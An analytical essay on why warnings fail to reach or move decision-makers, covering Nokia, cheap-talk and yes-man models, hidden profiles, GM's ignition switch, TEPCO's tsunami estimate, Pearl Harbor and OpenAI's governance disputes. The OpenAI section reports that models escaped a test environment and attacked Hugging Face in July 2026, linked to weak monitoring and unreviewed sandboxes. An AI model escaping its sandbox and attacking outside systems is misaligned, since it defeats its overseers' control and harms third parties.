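In 2007 Nokia sold about half of the world's smartphones. By 2010 its share was 34%, and the following year it gave up its own phone software for Microsoft's. To find out why, Vuori and Huy (2015) conducted 76 interviews with Nokia's managers and engineers and with outside experts for *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*. They concluded that top managers were afraid of Apple, Google and the shareholders, while middle managers were afraid of the top managers and of each other.

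Interviewees described a chairman who shouted at people in front of their colleagues, and an executive who pounded a table so hard that fruit flew off it. Middle managers agreed to deadlines they did not believe in. One software unit kept quiet about a delay because it expected another unit to admit to one first, which would let the quiet unit ask for six more weeks. One manager recalled a supervisor who had staff move the points on a chart to give a better impression.

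These reports affected decisions. A top manager said that products came out one or two years late, although people always described them as one or two months from being ready. Nobody started an improvement that would take six months, because it seemed likely to delay a phone that was supposedly nearly finished.

Nokia's middle managers kept quiet about their own delays, for which they could be blamed, but other bad news reached the top quickly. Nokia knew about the iPhone roughly a year before its launch, and when a middle manager pointed out that Nokia had no touch screens, the chief executive forwarded the message and asked for action. A general reluctance to carry bad news should have held this message back too, since a powerful new competitor was terrible news for him. The managers' silence about their delays therefore fits fear of punishment better than general reluctance.

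Self-interest could also explain this behavior. Product teams competed for money, and one manager compared the competition to sales work, where the team that promised the earliest date had the advantage. Such a manager would exaggerate even to a gentle boss. When Vuori and Huy asked about this directly, another manager said he had known that silence would hurt him more later, and compared it to putting off a visit to the dentist. They also found that a few managers with money and achievements of their own were less afraid and more outspoken. One, who had earned millions of euros, confronted top managers openly. But he also had less to gain from another promotion, so his example doesn't clearly show whether fear or ambition keeps other managers quiet.

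Interviews are weak evidence of why people withheld bad news. People do not always know why they kept quiet, and after a famous failure it is easier to admit to having been afraid than to having wanted a bigger budget. To guard against faulty memory, Vuori and Huy asked people at different levels about the same events, pressed for concrete incidents and checked the answers against documents, some of them from before the collapse. They also sent their findings to 331 former managers and invited them to disagree. Of the 37 who replied, 34 confirmed the main points, but the 294 who did not reply may have disagreed.

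Interviews at Nokia alone cannot show that fear caused the company's failure. Vuori and Huy note that Steve Jobs also frightened his managers at Apple. They suggest that his staff could not mislead him because he understood the technology, whereas Nokia's top managers lacked software expertise and had to believe what they heard. Some of Nokia's middle managers did warn of a delay of at least six months but were told to run faster, so honest reports would not always have changed the decision.

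### Cheap talk and traffic-light reports

Even a fearless manager may give vague reports if his interests differ slightly from his superior's. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, analyses this using a model of *cheap talk*, meaning claims that the sender can make freely and the recipient cannot check.

Suppose a project's health is a number from 0 (hopeless) to 1 (perfect), with every value equally likely. A manager knows the number, but the executive does not. The executive wants her estimate to be as accurate as possible. The manager wants her estimate to be 0.05 above the truth, perhaps because that would protect his budget.

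An adviser who wants almost the same thing as a decision-maker still cannot credibly give her an exact figure. If she believed exact figures, he would report a project at 0.60 as 0.65. If she learned to subtract 0.05, he would add 0.10, and so on.

Broad categories can work because they make small exaggerations impossible. With a bias of 1/20, the most informative set of reports that both sides can rely on has three categories, such as red, amber and green.

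| Report | True health of the project | The executive's best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Amber | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Green | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

A manager whose project is at 0.40 would like the executive to believe it is at 0.45. If he reports amber, she will believe it is at 0.30, which is 0.15 lower than he would like. If he reports green, she will believe it is at 0.73, which is 0.28 too high, so he prefers to report amber, the truth. The boundaries between colours are set at the points where a manager would be equally satisfied reporting either colour.

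In general, *N* different messages are possible only if

2 × *N* × (*N* − 1) × bias < 1

With a bias of 1/20, staff can use at most three messages, because three give 0.6 and four give 1.2, which is over the limit. A bias of 1/100 would allow up to seven. A bias of 1/4 or more leaves only one, so the report conveys no information. These are upper limits, because an executive can always ignore reports, and her staff then have no reason to make them informative.

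Many companies report on projects in traffic-light colours, usually for convenience. The example here also has three messages, but that number depends on the chosen bias. The model suggests that a ten-point scale might add no information, because people would blur the extra points. Green covers more than half the scale, so the executive learns least about the projects that are healthy enough for her to consider releasing. She could get finer reports by reducing the manager's stake in her decision, or by asking for test results that she can check, which would no longer be cheap talk.

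The executive in the model knows that green starts at 0.47, so she is never fooled, but Nokia's top managers were. Cheap talk can therefore explain why reports are vague, but a superior is deceived only if she also underestimates how far her staff's interests differ from hers. Many receivers in the experiment by Jin and colleagues made a similar mistake when they were too trusting of senders who stayed silent.

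### Yes-men

In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), the economist Canice Prendergast showed that people may distort reports even when they do not care what the superior decides. A superior often cannot see how carefully a subordinate has investigated a question, so she judges his work by comparing his answer with her own impression. If he can guess her impression, he does best by moving his answer towards it.

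Suppose a director privately puts the chance of a flaw at 1%, a tester's evidence points to 5%, and the two estimates deserve equal weight. Their average is 3%, which is above her threshold of 2%, so she should hold the model back. But if the tester guesses her opinion and lowers the reported figure to 2%, the average falls to 1.5% and she releases the model. She is also more confident than she should be, because she treats the tester's figure as independent when it partly reflects her own opinion.

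A tester who fits his report to the director's opinion will play down a danger if she seems confident and exaggerate it if she seems alarmed. This distinguishes him from someone with a stake in the release, who should err only towards releasing. It would help if the director kept her opinion to herself until she had the report. When Linda Ham restated the analysis of the foam strike on Columbia in increasingly definite terms, everyone on the call could tell which answer she expected.

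Prendergast's argument applies where superiors have to rely on their own judgement of the work. If later events show who was right, a company can reward accuracy directly. That is hard with rare disasters, because a tester who wrongly calls a 5% risk negligible will usually look correct afterwards.

### Hidden profiles

Groups can miss a danger even when nobody is afraid to speak up or gains from staying silent. For example, three managers might have to decide whether to release a model. All of them know the same four reasons to release it, and each also knows two reasons to wait that the others do not. Each manager sees four reasons against two and favours release, but together they have six reasons to wait and only four to release. Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*, because people can see the better choice only when they combine what they know.

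Garold Stasser and William Titus tested whether groups pool information that only some members hold in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). Groups of four students chose among three fictional candidates for student president, one of whom was the best qualified. When every member had read all the information, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided the information so that his advantages were scattered among the members, fewer than a quarter did, although the members of each group still had all the facts between them.

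Part of the reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose each person in a group of four has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know. The chance that somebody mentions a fact known to all four is

1 − 0.7⁴ = 76%

but the chance for a fact that only one of them knows is still 30%. The initial preferences make this worse, because people who already agree have little reason to keep talking.

*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) is a meta-analysis of 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned far more of the information that all members had than of the information that only one member had, a difference of two standard deviations. When members had to pool what they each knew to find the best answer (a "hidden profile"), groups were eight times less likely to find it than groups in which every member had all the information. Talking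 in person rather than through a computer made no difference.

These experiments show that dividing knowledge among people is enough to cause the problem, but not how often this happens in companies. Researchers arranged the facts so that everyone would start out wrong. In a company, the facts might be divided in a harmless way, or colleagues might know whom to ask. On the other hand, the students sat in the same room, while people who each know part of a technical problem may never meet.

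### Structural secrecy or concealment at General Motors?

Vaughan's *structural secrecy*, in which the division of work, documents and authority unintentionally hides information, resembles a hidden profile spread across departments and years. General Motors (GM) is a hard test of the idea because some people there had an obvious reason to keep quiet.

GM fitted a faulty ignition switch to the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars. The key could slip from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving, which stalled the engine, cut power assistance to the steering and brakes, and disabled the airbags when the driver was most likely to crash. GM took about a decade to recall the cars. Bloomberg (2015) reported that 2.59 million cars were recalled over the switch and that at least 124 deaths were linked to it.

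In 2014 GM asked Anton Valukas, a former US attorney, to find out why its recalls had taken so long. His team interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected over 41 million documents. His main findings, presented to the Senate in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (Valukas, 2014), show who had which information.

| Period | What people at GM knew | What they were missing |
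|---|---|---|
| 2004–2005 | Engineers knew that the key could slip and stall the car | Those investigating did not realise that this disabled the airbags |
| 2006 | One engineer approved a stiffer switch but kept the old part number | Investigators did not know that the switch had changed |
| From 2007 | Staff had noticed that airbags were failing to open in Cobalt crashes | They had not connected this with the switch |
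| 2011 | Staff knew of a pattern and suspected the switch | They could not explain why newer cars were safer |
| 2013 | An expert working for a victim's lawyer took two switches apart, and GM learned that the part had changed | Nothing essential, but the recall took another ten months |

The early years fit structural secrecy well. Because the engineers did not treat stalling as a safety problem, they discussed repairs in terms of cost, and nobody saw a reason to alert senior management. Two committees considered possible fixes. Valukas (2014) writes in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company Regarding Ignition Switch* that one of them deliberately included engineers who worked on different parts of the vehicle, so that someone would recognise when a problem affected other functions. This was a sensible precaution against a hidden profile, but it did not work.

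Because the part number had not changed, investigators then reasoned correctly from a false assumption. They found far fewer airbag failures in cars from model year 2008 onwards. According to the records, every car had the same switch, so the switch could not easily explain the difference, and the cause seemed to lie elsewhere. This error in the parts records delayed the answer for years.

But the same event is also the best evidence of concealment inside GM. The engineer who approved the new switch had also approved the original, which fell far short of GM's own specification. When safety engineers later asked him, he said he had never changed the switch. Valukas described keeping the same part number as concealing the change. It is harder to establish whether the engineer meant to mislead anyone.

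After 2011, ignorance explains much less of GM's delay. The company's outside lawyers had warned that it might have to pay punitive damages for neglecting the problem, but the investigation still drifted. The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released* describes employees who hesitated to report problems to their superiors or put safety concerns in writing. Employees called it the "GM nod" when everyone in a meeting agreed to a plan and then did nothing. The reluctance to write things down suggests that employees feared blame or lawsuits, and the nod suggests that they didn't see the problem as their responsibility.

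In 2015 GM settled a criminal case and, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2015), admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect to the safety regulator and had misled consumers. The admission covered the period from the spring of 2012 to about February 2014, as the Transportation Department's inspector general reports in *General Motors Agrees to Deferred Prosecution Agreement and a $900 Million Forfeiture*. Structural secrecy therefore cannot be the complete explanation. But the admission concerns what GM hid from the regulator and the public, and employees could have hidden the defect from both without telling their own chief executive.

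Most of the evidence on that question comes from Valukas. Insurance Journal (2014) summarised his finding that top officials, including chief executive Mary Barra, had known few details about the switches. It also noted that he chaired Jenner & Block, one of GM's outside law firms. Barra had helped to hire him. In Time (2014), the consumer advocate Ralph Nader objected that GM had commissioned the report about itself, and quoted a senator who was also critical of it.

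The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas re* (2014) accused Valukas of leaving out material showing that GM's top management regarded stalling as a safety defect. The group's separate *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* pointed out that stalling had led to more than 300 safety recalls, and that GM had lost a major court case on the subject. It also said that Valukas had interviewed no one about the 2001 decision to use the weaker switch, and had ignored 2,004 death and injury claims that GM itself had reported to the regulator.

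The complaint about stalling is the most damaging, because the innocent explanation of the early years depends on engineers having believed that a stall was only an inconvenience. Even if they did, the company had lost a case over stalling and so knew enough to correct them. Either that knowledge never reached the engineers, which would be structural secrecy again, or some of them knew and preferred the cheaper classification.

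Valukas had access to top executives' hard drives and checked witnesses' accounts against documents. His report was harsh, and 15 people lost their jobs, according to DBusiness' *GM Receives 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Report*. But a company can sincerely want to expose failures among its engineers and lawyers and be much less willing to look for them in the chief executive's office. Prosecutors, who did not work for GM, charged no individuals. That is only weak evidence in the executives' favor, because the chief prosecutor told reporters that his office had to apply the laws as it found them, "not as we wish they might be", according to Courthouse News.

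## Warnings that reach decision-makers and are set aside

In June 2008, a senior executive at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) learned that a tsunami more than 15 metres high might hit the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, where the main reactor buildings stood 10 metres above the sea. He asked for more research. In March 2011, a tsunami about 15 metres high flooded the plant, and three reactors melted down.

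Cases like this cast doubt on the claim that better reporting would prevent bad decisions. A decision-maker may receive a warning and reject it. If she has made clear what she does not want to hear, another reporting channel may only bring her more reports to ignore. A warning may also stand out only in hindsight, because people have forgotten the many other warnings about problems that never occurred.

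### The tsunami estimate at TEPCO

When the government licensed the Fukushima Daiichi plant, between 1966 and 1972, the design assumed a tsunami of at most 3.1 metres, the height a wave from a 1960 earthquake in Chile had reached at a nearby port. In 2002 TEPCO raised the figure to 5.7 metres, and later to 6.1, using a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. The Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations' *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011) notes that this method counted only tsunamis that had left reliable historical records.

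The same year, a government earthquake research body concluded that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the ocean trench off the coast, including off Fukushima. It put the chance of one somewhere along the trench within 30 years at 20%, according to the Association for the Study of Failure, a Japanese group that studies accidents. In the spring of 2008, TEPCO calculated that such an earthquake would produce a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres at Fukushima Daiichi.

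| When | Who | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Masao Yoshida, who ran the department that managed the nuclear plants' equipment | The estimate |
| June 2008 | Sakae Muto, a senior executive in the nuclear division | The estimate |
| February 2009 | Tsunehisa Katsumata, the chairman | Yoshida's remark in a meeting that some people thought a tsunami of about 14 metres possible |
| By June 2010 | Ichiro Takekuro, Muto's superior | The estimate |
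| March 7, 2011 | The nuclear safety regulator | The estimate, four days before the tsunami |

Muto decided that TEPCO should ask the Society of Civil Engineers to review the question before building anything. The board never discussed the estimate.

TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report (Interim Report)* defends this decision by calling the calculation hypothetical. Nobody had yet agreed on a model of an earthquake off Fukushima, so the engineers borrowed one from the coast about 200 kilometres to the north. A second calculation, based on a tsunami in the year 869, gave more than 9 metres, but TEPCO considered it unreliable because its underlying model was unfinished. In June 2009, a year after Muto saw the first estimate, the company asked the society to study both questions.

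These were real weaknesses in the estimate, but poor reasons to leave the plant as it was. An uncertain estimate of 15 metres can be too low as well as too high. The Investigation Committee thought TEPCO should have taken specific measures, because written records cover few tsunamis and a large flood can disable many safety systems at once. According to the committee's main report, one TEPCO employee told investigators that staff had not planned for such events because if you started to consider natural disasters, "there'd be no end to it".

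Muto had the number, so its omission cannot explain his decision. Information was still lost elsewhere in the company. The directors heard nothing as a board, and Katsumata heard that "some people" thought a huge wave possible, which is a much weaker warning than hearing that the company's own engineers had calculated one.

Telling the regulator sooner may not have helped. In 2009 TEPCO gave it the estimate of about 9 metres, well above the 6.1 metres the plant was prepared for, and the regulator did not ask for any construction work. Officials later said they had told TEPCO on March 7, 2011 to improve its defences quickly, but TEPCO denied receiving this instruction.

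### What the courts decided

Japanese judges have disagreed about whether TEPCO's executives could have foreseen the disaster.

| Date | Case | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Evacuees against the state, Supreme Court | The state is not liable |
| July 2022 | Shareholders against former executives, Tokyo District Court | Four executives must pay TEPCO 13.32 trillion yen |
| March 2025 | Criminal negligence, Supreme Court | Muto and Takekuro are not guilty |
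| June 2025 | The shareholders' case on appeal, Tokyo High Court | The executives owe nothing |
| September 2026 | Evacuees against the state and TEPCO, Osaka District Court | TEPCO must pay some of the evacuees, but the state is not liable |

The criminal case began with acquittals in 2019. The trial court doubted that the 2002 earthquake assessment was objectively reliable, according to *News Watch*, published by the Japanese anti-nuclear group CNIC. In the shareholders' case, the judge found that the company's leaders had failed to prepare properly for a tsunami (Fortune, 2022). An acquittal and a civil award can both be right, since a criminal conviction requires stronger proof. But in June 2025 the High Court rejected the civil claim too, ruling that the executives "cannot be found to have had this foreseeability" (Taipei Times, 2025).

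Hiroyuki Kawai, a lawyer for the shareholders, objected that nobody can yet predict earthquakes and tsunamis, so by the court's reasoning nobody could ever be liable for neglecting safety. IMPO's *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster* reports that the shareholders planned to appeal.

The disagreement is easier to understand once the cost of acting enters the calculation. Suppose that watertight doors and generators on higher ground would have cost 50 billion yen and had an even chance of preventing a loss of 13 trillion. They were worth buying if the chance of such a flood during the plant's remaining life was above

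50 billion / (0.5 × 13 trillion) = about 0.8%

Suppose closing the plant until a sea wall was ready would have cost 1 trillion yen and would certainly have prevented the loss. The closure was worth it only if the chance of a flood was above about 8%. If one in ten of the earthquakes in the 2002 assessment would have flooded the plant, the chance was 2% over 30 years, enough to justify the doors but not the closure. A manager who thought the assessment only 50% likely to be right should still have bought the doors.

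All these figures except the 20% and the 13 trillion yen are invented, but they show how the same warning can justify one precaution and not another. According to CNIC, the High Court's ruling cited the lost electricity and higher prices that would result from halting the plant. Someone who considers only a shutdown will demand a much more certain warning than someone considering doors.

The cases against the state depend more on whether precautions would have worked. In 2022 the Supreme Court reasoned that the real earthquake was so much larger than the predicted one that a sea wall built to the estimate would probably not have kept the water out. Judge Mamoru Miura dissented, arguing that TEPCO could also have made the plant's buildings watertight. Lower courts have followed the majority. Zhang (2026), in *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*, reports that the Osaka court thought the accident would have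 been hard to avoid even if the government had regulated TEPCO. This would suggest that even a perfect flow of information could not have saved the plant, but the argument is much stronger for the sea wall than for watertight doors and protected generators.

### Leaders who do not want to know

On June 17, 1941, five days before Germany invaded the Soviet Union, the head of Soviet state security sent Joseph Stalin a report in which an informant in the German air ministry said Germany was ready to attack. Stalin wrote an obscenity on the report and called the source a "disinformer".

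Stalin's subordinates already knew what he believed. In March the head of military intelligence, Filipp Golikov, had sent him a report that described German plans fairly accurately but concluded that talk of war that spring was disinformation from British or even German intelligence. A separate channel around Golikov would not have helped, because Stalin had plenty of channels and distrusted what came through them. He had some reason for distrust, since Britain wanted the Soviet Union in the war and several predicted invasion dates had passed without an attack.

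Few executives threaten anyone as Stalin did, but a leader can also avoid information politely. Saying "I trust the team, I don't need the details" has much the same effect when the details would make a profitable decision uncomfortable.

Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang studied this kind of avoidance in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007). In the basic version of their experiment, each participant could choose $6 for himself and $1 for a stranger, or $5 each. About 74% chose $5 each, giving up a dollar to be fair.

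In another version, the participant still knew that A paid him $6 and B paid him $5, but did not know what the stranger would receive. Half the time the payments were the same as before, and half the time the stranger's payments were swapped, so that A was better for both of them. The participant could click a button to find out which, at no cost. About 44% did not click. Among participants whose payments were the same as in the basic version, only 38% chose B.

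Many people who would have been fair if they had known the consequences therefore preferred not to know, and took the extra dollar. The 38% figure comes from only 16 people, but later research supports the result. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra, Leib and colleagues, 2023) combined 56 comparisons of this type, covering 6,531 participants, and found that on average 40% avoided information they could easily have had. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could stay ignorant than when the researchers gave them the information.

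The second result partly answers the objection that a leader who does not want to know will ignore whatever information arrives. Some people behave worse only because they can avoid learning the facts, and they behave better when someone tells them. Others will take the extra dollar either way. A company can't easily tell which kind of chief executive it has, but it can make sure she receives the unwelcome figures without having to ask.

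An executive launching a product faces different incentives from laboratory participants deciding over small sums of money. Releasing a dangerous model may ruin her own company, so she has a reason to learn about the danger, which the participants lacked. She may also have a stronger reason to avoid learning about it, because what she knew could later matter in court.

### Pearl Harbor and hindsight

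On November 27, 1941, ten days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, American commanders in Hawaii received warnings. The navy's message was "to be considered a war warning", but the targets it listed were in Southeast Asia. The army commander in Hawaii, who received a similar message, prepared for sabotage and had his aircraft parked close together so they would be easier to guard, which also made them easier to bomb.

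In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter argued that American officials had plenty of *signals*, her word for evidence pointing to the attack, but these were mixed with far more *noise*, evidence that pointed elsewhere or meant nothing. For example, American code-breakers decoded a Japanese request for the positions of ships in Pearl Harbor. Japan was also asking its agents about ships in Manila, Panama and ports on the American west coast, so the request looks like an obvious clue only in hindsight.

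More than an hour before the bombing of Pearl Harbor began, a US destroyer attacked a submarine near the harbour entrance and reported it. The fleet's commander, Admiral Husband Kimmel, decided to wait for confirmation because he had received so many mistaken reports of submarines.

In *The Intelligence Failure of Pearl Harbor* (1991), historian David Kahn disputed Wohlstetter's account. He argued that the Americans had too few signals rather than too much noise, since none of the decoded messages mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor. If he is right, the main failure was in collecting intelligence, and decision-makers would have learned little more from better reporting.

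Knowing what happened makes it hard to judge what people could have seen at the time. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had students read about a little-known war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimate from those facts how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who did not know the outcome put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57%. Students told that the Gurkhas had won put the chance of a Gurkha victory at 38%, compared with 21% among those who did not know the outcome.

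In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students the outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. They still rated that outcome as more likely than did students who had not been told. An investigator who sincerely tries to ignore the fact that a disaster happened may therefore still exaggerate how obvious the danger was.

Investigators can account for hindsight bias, without excusing everyone who ignored a warning, by counting the other warnings of the same kind. At Pearl Harbor there were a great many. At Fukushima, TEPCO had only a handful of tsunami calculations, and the two it set aside both gave heights far above what the plant could withstand, so it is much harder to excuse TEPCO by saying that those warnings were lost among others.

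### What false alarms cost

Suppose staff at an AI company warn the chief executive about risks 100 times a year, each time asking for a two-week halt to a project. Each halt causes a loss of 1 unit. One of the warnings is about a real danger, which will cause a loss of 49 units if nobody acts, but nobody knows which warning that is.

If she halts the project every time, she loses 100 units to prevent a loss of 49. She would lose less by ignoring every warning, but she would certainly miss the real one. She can also have someone spend a day checking each warning, which uses 0.05 units, and halt only when the check confirms the warning. Suppose the check confirms the real danger 90% of the time and wrongly confirms 5 of the 99 false alarms.

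| Policy | Checks | Halts | Average loss from a missed danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt for every warning | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Ignore every warning | 0 | 0 | 49 | 49 |
| Check, then decide | 5 | 5.9 | 4.9 | 15.8 |

An executive can therefore be right to refuse most requests for a halt, and an investigator who later reads only the one warning that proved accurate will judge her too harshly. But she would rarely have good reason to refuse to spend a day checking a warning. Staff who raise warnings can help by asking for that check before they ask for a halt.

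Decision-makers should be careful about discounting people whose earlier warnings came to nothing. Suppose an engineer objected to ten launches, NASA flew all ten, and nothing went wrong. If each launch carried a 5% risk of disaster, the chance that all ten would succeed was still 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Suppose also that a manager initially thought it equally likely that the launches the engineer objected to each carried this 5% risk or that they carried none. After ten safe flights, the manager should still think it about 37% likely that the risk was real. The engineer's credibility should fall, but by much less than people tend to assume.

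Kimmel had better grounds for doubt because sailors can often find out within hours whether a reported submarine was there. When an event is rare, such as a tsunami or a shuttle disaster, a year without one does not show that the warning was false.

### The reports about OpenAI

In the New York Times article *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman describe emails in which two employees told top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The employees sent the emails months before OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

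According to DT Next's reprint of the article, executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI then added no security measures. They also said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the everyday security decisions, and that chief executive Sam Altman was not closely involved.

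Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) followed in November and traced internal security warnings back to before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. In the full text, carried by The Indian Express, five people said employees had taken their concerns to top leaders and the board. Some employees had concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. Their main worry was that outsiders, including foreign governments, could steal OpenAI's technology, partly because anyone with access to its code could see details of many unrelated projects. Three people also said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the *sandboxes*, closed environments where researchers test new models.

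In 2023, OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a memo about the danger of Chinese spying and shared it with some board members after an outsider had broken into the company's internal messages. OpenAI later fired him, but says the firing was unrelated to these concerns. According to SweClockers' *Open AI hackat*, the company said its leaders had reached a different conclusion about security.

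OpenAI disputes that it ignores warnings. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the New York Times that the company takes security concerns seriously, has internal channels for reporting them and has slowed some AI development. Another spokesperson, Elana Widmann, told Reuters that it invests heavily in security. OpenAI also said that it now reviews its internal tools regularly and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted repositories. One of Reuters' sources said that the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* reproduces a November 3 post in which OpenAI announced more security work and higher rewards for people who report flaws.

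The emails are the strongest evidence, because the New York Times saw them and the employees wrote them before the breakout. The claim that nothing changed afterwards rests on the employees' word. Readers cannot tell where the unnamed sources worked, what they could see or whether they had a grievance. The article discloses that the New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright.

Hindsight is a problem here too, because reporters looked for warnings after a well-known failure, and no outsider knows how many other warnings OpenAI's executives received or how many of those were mistaken. The Reuters article is mostly about the fear of spies, which is a different concern from models escaping a test. Only the complaints about monitoring and unreviewed sandboxes clearly relate to the July attack, and neither article shows that better monitoring would have stopped it.

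Still, if the New York Times describes the executives' answer fairly, it was a bad one. They explained the drawbacks of a delay but apparently not why they thought the danger was small, which they needed to do to show that the risk was below a threshold. Their staff would also have learned that a warning was unwelcome if it threatened a release date. Outsiders could draw a similar lesson from Stuckey's response to researchers from the security company Hacktron, who showed in July that they could break into OpenAI's systems. He wrote that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.

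### Rejecting a warning properly

Leaders may say "We have looked at this and we are going ahead" whether they rejected a warning for good reasons or simply dismissed it. In a reasoned rejection, unlike a dismissal, the decision-maker records her reasons, including how likely she thinks the harm is, and states what would make her reopen the question.

Suppose a tester's warning raises an executive's estimate of the chance of a serious flaw to 1.5%. This is still below her 2% threshold, so she releases the model. She could reply to the tester: "I put the chance of a serious flaw at 1.5%, because the attack works only with access that customers do not have. If anyone makes it work without that access, we will suspend the model the same day. The head of testing will check every Friday whether anyone has." The tester may still disagree, but he would know what evidence would change her mind and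 who is looking for it.

Evidence only about a third more common among flawed models than among sound ones would raise her estimate from 1.5% to the 2% threshold. If the warning had raised the estimate to only 0.1%, she could reasonably set a much more demanding condition.

The condition has to be something people can notice before the harm happens. "If new evidence emerges" is too vague, and "if an attack succeeds" may be too late. A deadline also helps, because without one a question that needs more study can stay open indefinitely.

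TEPCO had grounds for doubting the 15-metre estimate, and it rightly accepted that the answer might change when it referred the question to the Society of Civil Engineers. But it was still waiting for the society's answer when the tsunami came, almost three years after Muto saw the estimate, and in the meantime it had not taken even inexpensive precautions in case the estimate was correct. At OpenAI, "a different conclusion" could describe either a reasoned rejection or a dismissal. The company has not published its reasons for that conclusion or said what would have changed it.

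Writing down the reasons for setting aside a warning also protects against hindsight, because an investigator can read what the executive believed before anyone knew the outcome. This takes time, but a line or two is enough for most warnings. Lawyers may object that opponents could use the record in court, and the General Motors employees who hesitated to put safety concerns in writing may have had the same worry. But good reasons for going ahead are much easier to prove if the executive wrote them down at the time.

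## What AI company boards, executives and governments were told, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI did not tell its board in advance that it would release ChatGPT in November 2022, according to Helen Toner, then a director. The board ran the nonprofit that controlled the company, and it could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. It did so a year later, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Altman returned within days, and Toner lost her seat.

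The claims about this dispute deserve different amounts of trust because some come from a podcast, others from sworn testimony and a few from documents written at the time.

### The launch of ChatGPT

Toner made her claim about ChatGPT in a May 2024 podcast interview, which Meyer (2024) summarised in *Sam Altman's reputation gets dragged further into the mud*. She also said that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's Startup Fund, and that "on multiple occasions" he had given directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. As a result, she said, the board could hardly know how well those processes worked or what needed to change. She was not under oath and had recently lost a dispute with Altman.

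Another former director, Shivon Zilis, supported Toner's account of the launch in sworn testimony in 2026. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), Zilis said the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". She was testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and she works for one of his companies and is the mother of four of his children. But Toner had said much the same two years earlier, and OpenAI did not dispute the point in the reply that Meyer quotes, so the directors probably did not know about the launch in advance.

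It is less clear that they would have stopped it. A director can complain that nobody consulted her even if she doesn't think the product is dangerous. The claim about safety processes is more serious because it would have affected every later decision. A director who wrongly believes that a review panel examines every new model will treat each release as evidence that the panel approved it.

TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists the deployment of GPT-4 in India among the red flags that led the board to fire Altman. The directors could have objected to the deployment even if they had known about it beforehand, so it is weaker evidence than the launch of ChatGPT that the board was not kept informed.

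### Murati's account of the safety board

OpenAI had an internal deployment safety board that reviewed new models before release. Mira Murati, the company's chief technology officer until 2024, described a dispute about it in a sworn deposition, and the court played the recording on May 6, 2026.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former CTO, testified that Altman had told her the company's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. She then checked with Jason Kwon, whom Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026) describes as the general counsel, and found that the two men's statements were "not the same thing". *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth.

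If she is right, Altman made a false statement rather than omitting or softening something. But he may instead have filtered what he heard. A lawyer might say that the rules do not strictly require a review, and a busy chief executive might innocently repeat this as "legal says we don't need one". Murati could compare what the two men told her, but she could not know what they had said to each other.

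She caught the discrepancy because Altman had told her whose opinion he was relying on, so she could check it in one conversation. If he had said only that the model was cleared, she would not have known whom to ask.

Murati now runs a competing company, which gives her a reason to damage Altman. But she also testified that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification when they fired him. She said her concern was that he told "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". Eastern Eye's *Mira Murati claims Sam Altman fostered rivalry among OpenAI executives* reports her saying that he chose his words by what he thought people wanted to hear. By her account, Altman did this to his own staff, whereas Prendergast's yes-men do it to please a superior.

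### A memo built on one person's screenshots

Much of the directors' information about Altman came from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a fellow director. In 2023 he told the three independent directors, Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, about his concerns. They asked for supporting screenshots, and he sent a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He confirmed this in a sworn deposition on October 1, 2025 (posted online as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*), and again at the trial.

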